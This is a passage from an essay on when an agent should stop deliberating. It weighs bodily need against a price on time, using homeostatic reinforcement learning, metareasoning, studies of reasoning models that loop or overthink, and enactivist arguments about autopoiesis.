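Since doing nothing increases the deficit, it seems that this scheme must punish delay. It does punish each moment of delay, but it pays everything back later. Over a series of steps, the rewards are

[*D*(0) − *D*(1)] + [*D*(1) − *D*(2)] + [*D*(2) − *D*(3)] + …

The total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because every drive in between is added once and subtracted once. A robot that starts 5 points short and finishes fully charged collects 25 − 0 = 25, whatever it did in between. If it waits, it loses reward as its deficit grows, but then it gets a larger reward for the larger recharge. Only a robot that never recharges ends up with less.

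**Discounting**, which means valuing a reward less the later it arrives, changes this. Suppose the robot multiplies rewards by 0.9 for every minute of delay. Its deficit still grows by 6 points a minute, and for simplicity the charger clears it at once.

| Minutes of waiting | Rewards in order | Total without discounting | Total with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | −96, then 121 | 25 | 12.9 |
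| 2 | −96, −168, then 289 | 25 | −13.1 |

The waiting robot now does worse because the losses come early and count almost fully, while the large reward that should repay them comes late. Yoshida and colleagues report that agents of this kind provably learn to keep their deviations from the set point small over the long term, and they say that the proof requires discounting. The reason is visible in the algebra. Writing γ (gamma) for the discount factor, here 0.9, an agent that finishes at its set point has

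discounted total = *D*(0) − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the drives along the way)

The second term is a penalty for each minute the agent spends in need. Without discounting, the discount factor γ is 1 and the penalty is zero. When γ is 0.9, the penalty is 2.5 for a minute at a deficit of 5 and 10 for a minute at a deficit of 10.

The pressure to act early therefore comes from both the discount factor and the body. The designer chooses the discount factor, which applies to any reward and doesn't require a body. The body determines how large the charge is at a given moment. A discount can also reflect mortality, since an agent with a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed each minute would be right to multiply rewards by 0.9 for each minute of delay. But that discount depends on dangers around the agent, which its battery gauge doesn't measure.

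Yoshida and colleagues also mention a connection with reward shaping, in which a programmer gives a learner extra points for progress. Suitably designed points speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, because they cancel out over a complete attempt. Undiscounted rewards for reducing drive cancel in the same way. They might teach a robot to find the charger sooner, but they give it no reason to go there now rather than later.

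### An agent that changes while it does nothing

Earlier versions of homeostatic reinforcement learning also lacked metabolic decay, according to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024). These versions kept the agent's internal state fixed while it was inactive, so an agent that sat and thought would be as hungry afterwards as before. Discounting would still give it some reason to hurry, but much less. In the table above, a robot whose deficit stayed at 5 would collect 22.5 after waiting for a minute, instead of 12.9.

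Laurencon and colleagues add the missing decay by letting the internal state drift even when the agent takes no action. Their model also uses continuous time instead of steps. The agent tries to minimize its discounted drive, added up over the rest of its life, which is a slightly different goal from collecting rewards for reducing drive. Under this goal, delay raises the total even in a short task without discounting, because later reductions in drive don't remove what has already been added.

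They tested the model with a simulated agent in a closed two-dimensional space containing two hidden resources, which could stand for something like protein and water. The agent started without knowing how its body would respond to its actions or how the world worked, and they report that it learned to look after its internal state. This is evidence that a program can learn to manage a body that runs down, but it doesn't show how decay affects deliberation, because the model has the agent choose an action at every instant and its equations leave out the time needed to compute the choice. Testing that effect would require letting the deficit grow while the agent is still deciding.

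### When a hungry agent should stop thinking

Suppose the battery robot is choosing which parcel to deliver first. Thinking for *t* seconds improves its choice by

10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/5)) points.

The first five seconds are worth about 6.3 points and the next five about 2.3, and no amount of thinking is worth more than 10. Meanwhile the deficit grows by 0.1 every second, and the drive is the square of the deficit. The robot should stop when another moment of thought would add as much to its drive as it adds to the quality of its choice. That happens when

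2e^(−*t*/5) = 0.2 × (starting deficit + 0.1*t*).

A fully charged robot should think for about 11 seconds. If it starts with a deficit of 5, it should stop after about 3.2 seconds. Thinking for 11 seconds would still gain 8.9 points, but it would add 12.2 to the robot's drive. At a deficit of 10, the robot should act at once, because even the first second of thinking would add more to its drive (2.0) than it would gain in points (1.8).

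This calculation treats the rise in drive as a loss. If the robot counted the later recharge as a gain that cancelled this loss, and did not discount, delay would again carry no penalty and the robot would have no reason to stop. The result also depends on squaring the deficit. If the drive equalled the deficit, the best stopping time would be about 15 seconds however hungry the robot was.

The answer also changes if the robot is thinking about where to recharge. Energy is worth more to an agent that is short of it, and Yoshida and colleagues list this as a basic property of homeostatic reinforcement learning. With a squared drive, one point of charge reduces the drive by 9 if the deficit is 5 (from 25 to 16) and by 19 if the deficit is 10 (from 100 to 81). So the value of finding a better charger roughly doubles when the deficit doubles. If the maximum gain from thinking rises from 10 points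 to 20 as the deficit rises from 5 to 10, the best stopping time increases only from about 3.2 seconds to about 3.3.

| Starting deficit | What the choice concerns | Most that thinking can gain | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parcels | 10 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | Parcels | 10 | 3.2 seconds |
| 10 | Parcels | 10 | At once |
| 5 | Energy | 10 | 3.2 seconds |
| 10 | Energy | 20 | 3.3 seconds |

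This cancelling doesn't depend much on the particular numbers, because hunger increases the importance of a point of energy by the same proportion whether the robot gains or loses it. When the choice is only about energy, the robot can ignore its hunger and keep thinking as long as each second of thought is likely to save more energy than it burns. The main exception is when the battery is so low that it might run out before the robot chooses.

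Hunger can also make other things seem less important. Yoshida and colleagues show that, with some drive functions, a need that an outcome does not satisfy reduces the value of that outcome. For example, suppose

drive = √(thirst⁴ + hunger⁴),

where thirst and hunger stand for the two deficits. With only one need, this is the same as squaring the deficit. An agent with a thirst of 2 that drinks one point of water then reduces its drive by 3 if it is not hungry, but by only about 0.8 if its hunger is 3. Hunger would then shorten thought about water in two ways, by making time more expensive and by making the choice matter less. In the parcel example, if a deficit of 5 also cut the most that thinking could gain from 10 points to 5, the robot would stop at once instead of after 3.2 seconds. A designer who simply added the two squared deficits together would not get this second effect, because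 then the value of water wouldn't depend on hunger at all.

Hunger cuts short thought about parcels, murals or appointments much more than thought about food. Dennett's robots had to rescue a battery from a bomb, and the bomb's timer would have been a better reason to hurry than hunger. If R1D1 had been running low on energy, each extra second spent on proofs would have done it more harm, but a sound plan for saving the battery would also have been more valuable.

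The robot in this example also has an estimate of how much another second of thought will help, which R1D1 lacked. A battery gauge measures some of what thinking uses up, but not how much thinking helps. If R1D1 had believed that its proof about the colour of the walls was about to produce something very valuable, it might have carried on even with a low battery. The robot could learn this estimate from earlier decisions or use a rough rule such as the seller's $15,000.

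Hunger also limits deliberation less when an agent regulates itself well, because its deficits stay small. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold. At first its temperature drops every time. After training, it shivers when it hears the bell, and the warmth this produces offsets the cold that follows. An agent that looked after its battery equally well would seldom be hungry. In the parcel example, where a robot without a deficit thinks longest, such an agent would still stop after 11 seconds, but hunger would rarely make it stop sooner.

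### What recent designs do with need

Engineers have begun to build internal needs into larger systems, mostly to decide what an agent should do rather than how long it should think. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews this work and proposes a general design. Interoception is an organism's sensing of its own internal condition. In a machine, the internal variables could include energy, temperature, strain on the motors or even the machine's uncertainty about its own estimates. Candia-Rivera would count these as interoceptive only if they help control what the machine does, so a battery reading that is only displayed on a screen would not qualify.

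The proposal uses these variables in two ways. The first is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The homeostatic cost grows as the variables leave their preferred ranges, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal trouble, much as survival takes priority in animals. Subtraction alone can't guarantee that, because if λ is 1, an action that earns 50 points and carries a homeostatic cost of 30 still beats a safe action that earns 10. A designer who wants survival to come first needs a λ large enough for every task the robot might face, or a separate rule that no reward can override.

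The second way is to let need control exploration, meaning how often the agent tries something other than the action that looks best. This rate depends on a number called the temperature. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 2 and another a value of 1. The agent picks the better one about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, about 73% at 1, and about 56% at 4.

Candia-Rivera describes two opposite ways to connect the temperature to the body. Under "conservative" regulation, a worsening internal state lowers the temperature, so a robot that is short of power sticks to the charger it knows. Under "active-search" regulation, a worsening state raises it, so the robot tries new places. Both have support in biology, the second because scarcity can encourage animals to take risks. Conservative regulation is usually better if the known charger still works, but if someone has removed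 it, repeated trips there will drain the battery. The robot can't tell from its low charge alone which situation it is in.

Neither setting directly shortens deliberation. The temperature takes effect after the agent has estimated the value of each action, and R1D1 would have got stuck making those estimates. Choosing at random in proportion to value does prevent deadlock, because two equally good bales of hay each get a 50% chance. But this works at any temperature, so it doesn't depend on hunger. Candia-Rivera also suggests that an agent's uncertainty could adjust its decision thresholds, meaning the amount of evidence it requires before it acts. Lowering these thresholds as the battery drained would limit thinking much more directly.

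*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests of a design with a battery. Several agents, which could represent drones, search for a hidden target among obstacles and in areas without satellite navigation. The agents combine three kinds of learning. They learn which radio signals tend to come before good or bad results, much as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. They also develop habits by trial and error, and they build a model of their surroundings and use it to plan.

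Shan and colleagues use a component called the motivational gate to monitor battery level and mission time. As these move away from their preferred ranges, the gate adds a growing cost to the agent's rewards, which discourages wasteful behaviour. The cost falls again once the agent is using its resources efficiently. Shan and colleagues add the cost to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it, and they keep it within limits so that a nearly empty battery doesn't disrupt learning. This makes the agent more stable, but the pressure to hurry stops increasing at some level of need, whereas the squared drive in the parcel example has no upper limit.

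The complete system learned faster than standard reinforcement learning methods, operated more safely and spent less time in areas where it was very uncertain. Shan and colleagues credit the Pavlovian part with the safer exploration and faster learning. Since the comparison is between a whole system and simpler ones, it can't show how much the battery signal contributed. A separate mechanism, not the battery, directly decides when the agent plans, by weighing habit against planning according to which has recently predicted events more reliably. A low battery can change the values that habit and planning both learn, making a shorter flight more attractive without reducing the calculation that goes into choosing it.

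The best evidence that needs make an agent act comes from simpler cases. Yoshida and colleagues report simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to fetch food to restore their internal state, without being rewarded for movement itself. This answers the worry that an agent might sit still forever because it has no reason to act. But those agents were learning how to move, and a planner that already knows how can still spend too long deciding where to go. A direct test would give such a planner the same task at several battery levels and count its planning steps before each move.

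Such a test would also need to include a planner with a clock but no battery. Shan and colleagues' gate already penalizes elapsed mission time in the same way as falling charge.

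## The case that a price on time is enough without a body

A planner that tracks time can have a reason to stop deliberating even if it has no battery level or other homeostatic variable to regulate. Suppose its designer subtracts a tenth of a point from its score for every second it deliberates. It should continue only while another second is likely to improve its choice by more than a tenth of a point. The penalty could also come from a customer who pays less for late parcels, or from a company that bills for computing time.

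**Metareasoning** is computer scientists' term for reasoning about whether further reasoning is worth the time it takes. If metareasoning works, the proposal to give an agent bodily needs looks like an indirect way of putting a price on time.

### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, the **value of computation** is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs a computation and then continues as well as possible, minus a penalty for the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that currently looks best.

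For example, suppose a delivery robot can take the north corridor, which is worth 10 points, or the south corridor, which is worth 16 if the door at the end is open and nothing if it is locked. The robot treats these as equally likely, so the south corridor is worth 8 on average, and without further computation the robot would go north. But it could work out from the building's timetable whether the door is open. It would then go south for 16 points half the time and north for 10 the other half, for an average of 13, which is 3 more than if it went north without checking. If each second of computation loses a tenth of a point, a 20-second computation has a value of 3 − 2 = 1, and the robot should do it. A 40-second computation has a value of 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot should go north immediately.

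The same calculation handles near-ties. If two appointments differ by at most a hundredth of a point, finding the better one can't gain more than that, so even one second of thought isn't worth it. The calculation also rules out R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls, since no result would have changed what the robot did with the wagon. But R1D1 would have needed to know this before it began the proof, and R2D1's mistake was to check every possible computation in advance.

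A price on time is simplest to apply when the agent already knows how much thinking helps. The parcel robot's choice improved quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a maximum of 10 points. At a constant price of 0.1 points a second, and with no battery at all, it should stop when

2e^(−*t*/5) = 0.1, which gives *t* = 5 ln 20, or about 15 seconds.

Other prices give other stopping times:

| Price per second | Best time to stop | Gain from thinking | Gain minus cost |
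|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.5 seconds | 9.95 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 15 seconds | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 seconds | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | At once | 0 | 0 |

A robot whose drive equalled its deficit also stopped after fifteen seconds. Its deficit grew by 0.1 every second, so its hunger had the same effect as a fixed price of 0.1 points a second. A squared drive puts a higher price on time when the robot is hungrier, but a designer can imitate that too. A flat price of about 1.06 points a second stops the robot after 3.2 seconds, as does a squared drive with a starting deficit of 5.

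If the price on time were zero, the robot would never have a reason to stop. The economist John Conlisk reaches the same conclusion about people in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). In his model, a person starts with a rule of thumb that takes no effort, and further effort gradually moves the decision towards the perfect choice. If deliberation costs nothing, the person deliberates forever.

Sometimes nobody has to choose the price on time. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* judges a planner by the total time it takes to reach its goal, so a second spent thinking counts as much as a second spent moving. The planner has to decide when to stay where it is and think further, and how many steps of an unfinished plan to commit to. Making these decisions carefully reduced the total time in several standard test problems.

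*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that operate a computer through its screen. Reasoning, using tools and checking results all add delay, and are worth it only if they help the agent carry out the task.

### Deciding how long to decide

The parcel robot knew in advance how much each second of thought would help. A real robot would have to work that out, which also takes time. It could then consider whether working it out was worthwhile, then whether considering that was worthwhile, and so on.

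The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the gambler already knows, so standard decision theory requires the gambler to bet as if they knew the digit. But computing it might cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

Conlisk sets out the regress by calling the original problem, such as which parcel to deliver first, P. Then F(P) is the problem of how much effort to put into P, F(F(P)) is the problem of how much to put into F(P), and so on. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt had used the phrase "optimal imperfection" for the ideal answer to F(P), which is to keep refining a decision until the expected gain from the next refinement only equals the value of the time and effort it would take. The 15-second rule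 is an example. Conlisk objects that F(P) is often harder than P, so it is odd to assume that someone who can't solve P will solve F(P) perfectly. He sees no reason to think the series usually converges, and he agrees with the economist Leif Johansen that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that the regress is harmless. In one of his examples, a person can choose between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person could take the $100. They could also test the number on a calculator, but they may not know whether the calculator can handle it. They could buy a book of algorithms that might settle that, but they may not know whether the book is any good.

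Lipman proves that a list of options can be complete, meaning that it includes every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about everything on the list. To complete it, the modeller may have to extend it through a series longer than the counting numbers. Lipman argues that once the list is complete, the modeller can safely assume that the person picks whatever looks best to them.

This is reassuring for economists but doesn't help a robot much. The proof shows that a complete list exists but not how to write one. Lipman also says that the modeller constructs the infinite series and the agent doesn't have to think through it. More importantly, his list can include procedures that never stop computing, so an agent could choose the best-looking option on it and still never act. Thorstad (2022) still treats the regress as a paradox that needs a solution.

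### Cheap ways out of the regress

Engineers stop the regress by making the decision about thinking much simpler than the thinking. One method is to judge each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald used this one-step lookahead in a program that played the board game Othello, described in their 1989 paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for games, while examining significantly fewer positions.

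Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption behind one-step lookahead doesn't hold in general. Suppose the north corridor is worth 10 points, and the south corridor's worth is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Checking one part can never change the robot's choice, because even a good result raises its estimate for the south corridor only to 9. A robot that looks one step ahead therefore checks nothing. But a quarter of the time both parts are good and the south corridor is worth 12, so a robot that is ready to check both gains half a point on average. If each check takes away a tenth of a point, it loses at most a fifth of a point. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that people still use one-step lookahead because finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and agents that look one step ahead outperform agents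 that do no metareasoning.

An agent can also learn how to deliberate before it faces a decision. *Learning to select computations* treats thinking as a series of moves, each of which changes the agent's beliefs and carries a penalty, until the agent decides to act. A program can learn a good rule for choosing these moves and later apply it quickly. Conlisk thinks people might also learn roughly how much to deliberate if they face many similar problems. He calls the conditions for this delicate, because the right amount of thought must stay the same from one problem to the next.

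In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian instead give the hard problem to the designer, who looks for the best program that a particular machine can run. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a real machine "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes". The designer also has to stop looking eventually, but usually has months, while the robot may have seconds.

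The crudest method is a fixed deadline. It will cut off some useful thought and allow some useless thought, but it will stop the agent even if the agent's estimates are completely wrong. A one-minute timer would have stopped R1D1's proofs however promising they seemed.

Rough rules can also work nearly as well as perfect ones. If the true price is 0.1 points a second but the parcel robot uses 0.2, it stops after 11.5 seconds and ends up with 7.8 points instead of 8.0. If it uses 0.05, it stops after 18.4 seconds and ends up with 7.9. It would gain very little by thinking harder about the price. But this depends on the gain from thinking levelling off smoothly. If thinking achieved nothing until a solution appeared at 20 seconds, a robot that stopped at 15 would have wasted all its effort.

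### Does hunger escape the regress?

A robot that weighs its growing hunger against the benefit of more thought faces the same regress as a robot with a clock, because it still has to estimate that benefit.

The regress disappears if a low charge simply interrupts whatever the robot is computing, but a timer can do the same. If the battery robot starts at a charge of 90 and its alarm is set to 30, the alarm goes off after 600 seconds. A ten-minute timer would have stopped the robot at the same moment.

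The gauge is better than the timer when the robot's condition varies. If the robot starts at 50, the alarm goes off after 200 seconds, or sooner if its computer is using more power than usual. The timer would let it think for the full ten minutes, which would drain its battery. The timer is better when the danger has nothing to do with energy, as with Dennett's bomb. Bodily need is therefore a hard-wired stop whose timing adjusts to the state of the body. In animals, evolution rather than a designer produced the settings. Hunger may be one source of the "intuitive grounds" on which people finally make decisions. An agent that can also deliberate about whether to obey the alarm, as a person does when fasting, could again deliberate forever.

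### Language models that never reach an answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally end the reasoning with a special marker. A model that never produces the marker never answers, which is the clearest current case of endless deliberation. It is also a good test of the argument about price, because somebody has to pay for the computing time each token takes.

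Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven fairly small models on six sets of programming tasks. Each model could produce up to 32,000 tokens per task, and a run counted as a failure if it reached that limit while the model was still reasoning. Most models rarely failed on simple tasks, but on several of the harder combinations of model and task, more than half the runs failed.

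The model was repeating itself in 94% of the failed runs, but it had almost never looped when it reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer. Twist and colleagues counted a loop only if the repeated text covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles, so they may have missed loops in which the model made the same point in different words. Long deliberation therefore differs from endless deliberation in these models, and a rule that treats all long reasoning as a fault would cut off some runs that were going to finish.

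In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) found a similar split in mathematics. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The limit was 10,000 tokens. The model finished reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. It got only 11.5% of the rest right. Among the hardest third of the problems, it correctly answered all 18 that it finished and none of the 41 that it didn't. This doesn't prove that stopping sooner would have helped, since the model may have failed to finish because it couldn't find the solution.

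Larger models seem better at stopping. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models with about 4 billion parameters that sometimes reasoned indefinitely, while larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. Twist and colleagues also found fewer failures as models in one family grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Results from small models therefore may not hold for the strongest current ones.

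*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) explains that a loop can last until the token limit if the chance of escaping at each repetition is small enough. About 37% of loops survive 100 repetitions if that chance is 1%, and about 99% do if it is 0.01%. Lowering the repeated token's likelihood by a fixed amount won't break the loop if the model favors that token strongly enough. One widely used repetition penalty has a ceiling in some loops. In all five models tested, adding a count-based term removed the loops that ran to the token limit. A capped penalty can be too weak for a machine without a body, as it could be for the drones whose battery penalty stopped rising.

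*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that models start repeating the same ideas before they repeat the same words, so a monitor that checks only for repeated text will detect the loop late.

A looping model's bill grows with every token, but the cost doesn't seem to affect what the model generates next. Similarly, getting hungry didn't make Damasio's patient with the appointment book decide any faster. A price on time, like a bodily need, works only if it is connected to the process that chooses the next step.

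### How often does more thinking spoil an answer?

A language model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after the reasoning has stopped helping. Sometimes this only wastes tokens, but the model can also reach the right answer and then change it.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured both effects in six models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They cut each chain of reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below that peak. Some of that fall is probably due to chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

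In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions that include pictures. The models' accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher on average if they had stopped at the first point where they could give the right answer. That is a generous measure, because stopping there requires knowing the answer, and a model that is guessing will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. Caldarella and colleagues doubt that luck explains much of the difference, because models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing right is easier.

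Other evidence that long reasoning is harmful comes from graphs in which accuracy falls as models think for longer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that these graphs can be misleading. For example, if three of four chains of reasoning currently have the right answer and two of those three finish, only one of the two still running is right. Accuracy among unfinished chains has dropped from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed. Easy problems tend to finish early, which leaves the hard ones.

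Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the answers. In one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but chains on easier problems finished and left the group, which lowered the average by 24.4 points. In every case they tested where accuracy among unfinished chains fell, it fell because of which chains remained.

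They also measured the harm directly by taking 379 points at which a smaller model had the right answer and letting it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even using the right answers to stop each chain at its best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one.

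This result differs from the 9 points that Guan and colleagues found mostly because the two studies used different sets of questions. On the collection of mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues mainly used, Guan and colleagues measured a fall of only 1.8 points. They measured larger falls in programming (12.4 points) and graduate-level science (17.0 points). The science questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses could explain part of that fall. Stopping early therefore does little for accuracy in mathematics and might do more elsewhere.

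It can still save a lot of tokens. Zhou and colleagues' perfect rule used 39% fewer, and they give a formula for when a saving of this kind is worthwhile:

value of continuing = (chance of being right at the end) − (chance of being right now) − (price × expected further tokens)

We can apply Russell and Wefald's value of computation to a language model. Suppose a model's current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 4,000 more tokens would raise that to 80%. If we deduct one percentage point from that gain for every thousand tokens, continuing is worth 5 − 4 = 1 point. If we deduct two, continuing is worth 5 − 8 = −3 points, and the model should answer now even though more thought would improve its chance of being right.

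### Token caps, early exit and training for brevity

A token cap is the language-model version of a timer. When the model reaches the cap, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model has to answer. Twist and colleagues found that a suitable cap raised one model's accuracy by almost 20 points. For another model, a cap cut the tokens used per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. They picked the best cap for each model after seeing the results, so these gains are upper limits. No single cap suited every model and problem. One model did best with no reasoning, while the larger models often kept improving on hard problems as the cap rose.

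Asking a model to be brief is much less reliable. A request to use at most 8,000 tokens reduced the share of runs over that limit from 36% to 22% in one model and had much less effect on most others. General instructions to keep the reasoning short lowered the largest model's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model rarely failed to finish without them.

Early exit is meant to stop each chain of reasoning at the right point while the model is still producing it. In principle it should beat a cap, because it can stop one attempt at a question early and let another continue. Guan and colleagues confirmed that its theoretical limit is higher, but the practical method they tested fell well short. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 versions of various stopping rules on their smaller model, and none both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

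One of their experiments shows why this is difficult. They took reasoning chains that had already reached the right answer and inserted a false remark that it was wrong. The model was then right 32% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 94% of the time if it could continue, so a rule that stopped it at that point would have made it wrong far more often. Oladri and colleagues used a model's internal activity after 50 tokens to predict whether it would ever finish, and did only slightly better than chance.

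A designer can also put a price on time during training. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and in one version gave it a bonus for short correct solutions. The bonus barely changed average accuracy on four tests, which was 56.9% with it and 57.0% without. But on the 2024 AIME, the model scored 58.5% with the bonus, compared with 61.8% without it and 60.5% before any of this training. The bonus seems to have discouraged the model from correcting its mistakes.

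Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding the parts of a solution that led toward a right answer and penalizing the parts that led away. The best version reached 59.5%. The method requires an answer key during training, but the result suggests that a designer should reward useful thought as well as penalize length. The three approaches fail in different ways. A cap reliably ends the reasoning but doesn't adapt to the problem, early exit can adapt but often gets the stopping point wrong, and a bonus for brevity can make the model worse at correcting itself.

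### Where the points come from

Defenders of the bodily view can accept that a price on time is enough to make an agent stop. Their best reply is that a price doesn't determine what is worth thinking about. In the studies of language models, an answer key or a set of tests determined that in advance. Without one, somebody has to decide how much a better answer is worth. At the same price per token, a thousand extra tokens may be too many for choosing a file name and far too few for checking a drug dose.

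A body can sometimes settle this by measuring what thinking uses and what it gains in the same unit. If the battery robot spends 30 seconds choosing between two chargers, it uses 3 points of charge. If the better charger saves it 5 points, thinking was worthwhile, and nobody had to decide how many points a second was worth. This works because the choice is about energy. For parcels, the designer still had to decide that the best choice was worth 10 points. The body could help there only if deliveries also earned the robot energy. Some experiments with language-model agents imitate this arrangement by deducting energy for the tokens the agents use.

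Those who favour a price can answer that a goal also determines what matters. A planner that tries to reach a place as quickly as possible has a reason to think about routes but not about the colour of the walls. The battery robot's designer chose its set point of 90, just as a designer might choose a price of 0.1 points a second. To show that the bodily view offers more than another way of setting a price, its defenders need to explain how an agent could have something at stake that no designer put there.

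## The case that only a body that can really die has needs

A living thing has something at stake that no designer put there, because it exists only as long as it keeps itself going. Enactivism, a school of cognitive science, starts from this fact and explains minds as growing out of the way organisms stay alive. Enactivists deny that a falling number in a program is a need. On their view, the battery robot has nothing to lose if its charge runs out, although its designer cares about the charge.

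Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, put this argument to people who build robots. The person who set a thermostat's dial wants the room to be warm, though an observer might attribute that want to the thermostat. They take the same view of a robot described by the researcher Domenico Parisi, which has two extra inputs for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer gives them those meanings. The robot would behave the same way if its programmer had called them input 7 and input 8. This objection applies equally to Lewis and Cañamero's robot with its red and green balls, and to any program that earns reward by reducing a drive.

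### Autopoiesis and precariousness

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela looked for a definition of life that would capture this difference. They called a system **autopoietic**, from the Greek for "self-making", if it continually produces its own parts, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings. The standard example is a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A robot's parts don't depend on each other in this way, since a factory made both its motors and its battery.

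**Precariousness** is the condition of a system that falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define a precarious system as one in which each process would tend to run down without the others, even if the physical conditions stayed the same. A robot's motor, by contrast, can sit on a shelf for a year and still work. The enactivists Beer and Di Paolo (2023) refine the idea in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a computer simulation called the Game of Life.

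The philosopher Hans Jonas connected precariousness with caring by comparing an organism with a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo exists whether its mechanism is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep going, because "to be going is its very existence". Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with continuing to exist, and that the torpedo is concerned with nothing. Froese and Ziemke add that a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, so its activity was never what kept it in existence. They admit that precariousness does not logically entail a meaningful point of view, and suggest judging the link by how much sense it makes of the rest of their theory.

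Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagine a robot on a table that must keep moving and must not fall off the edge. They count it as cognitive if it uses its senses to obey these rules. The rule to keep moving would prevent endless deliberation, at least while the robot obeyed it. Froese and Ziemke reply that the experimenter could just as easily add a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Breaking that rule would matter only to the experimenter. A cell is different because it stops existing if it stops maintaining itself.

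### What self-maintenance does for relevance

Froese and Ziemke think that self-maintenance also helps with the frame problem. Dennett's R2D1 deduced neutral facts about its plans and then had to label each one relevant or irrelevant. Froese and Ziemke argue that a self-maintaining system never encounters neutral facts, because its own organization determines what is significant to it. A bacterium that feeds on sugar, for example, doesn't have to rule out everything else in the water before sugar matters to it.

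This is plausible for bacteria, but an agent that plans, say, a delivery route meets new situations. Froese and Ziemke discuss an objection by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh that the same failure can need a different remedy in each situation. A hungry person who finds the shop closed might wait, try another shop or go home and cook, and hunger alone doesn't determine which is best. Mortality also didn't make Damasio's patient with the appointment book decide quickly. Froese and Ziemke can accept this, since they claim only that self-maintenance is necessary for a meaningful point of view, not that it is sufficient.

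Di Paolo noticed that autopoiesis is all or nothing, so by itself it implies only that an event is good if the system survives it. A nearly empty energy store would then be as good as a full one. He therefore added a second requirement, **adaptivity**, the ability to tell whether one's condition is moving towards the viability limit or away from it, and to respond. Suppose one battery robot has a charge of 20 and is losing 0.1 points a second, while another has a charge of 15 and is plugged in. The first will reach its limit of 10 in 100 seconds, and the second is in no danger. A gauge that shows only the level would make the second look worse off, but an adaptive system would also take into account whether the charge is rising or falling.

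Mortality alone therefore doesn't create a pressure that grows while an agent thinks. That pressure comes from tracking how close the agent is to its limit, which a program can do by monitoring a battery's charge.

### The ghost in the machine

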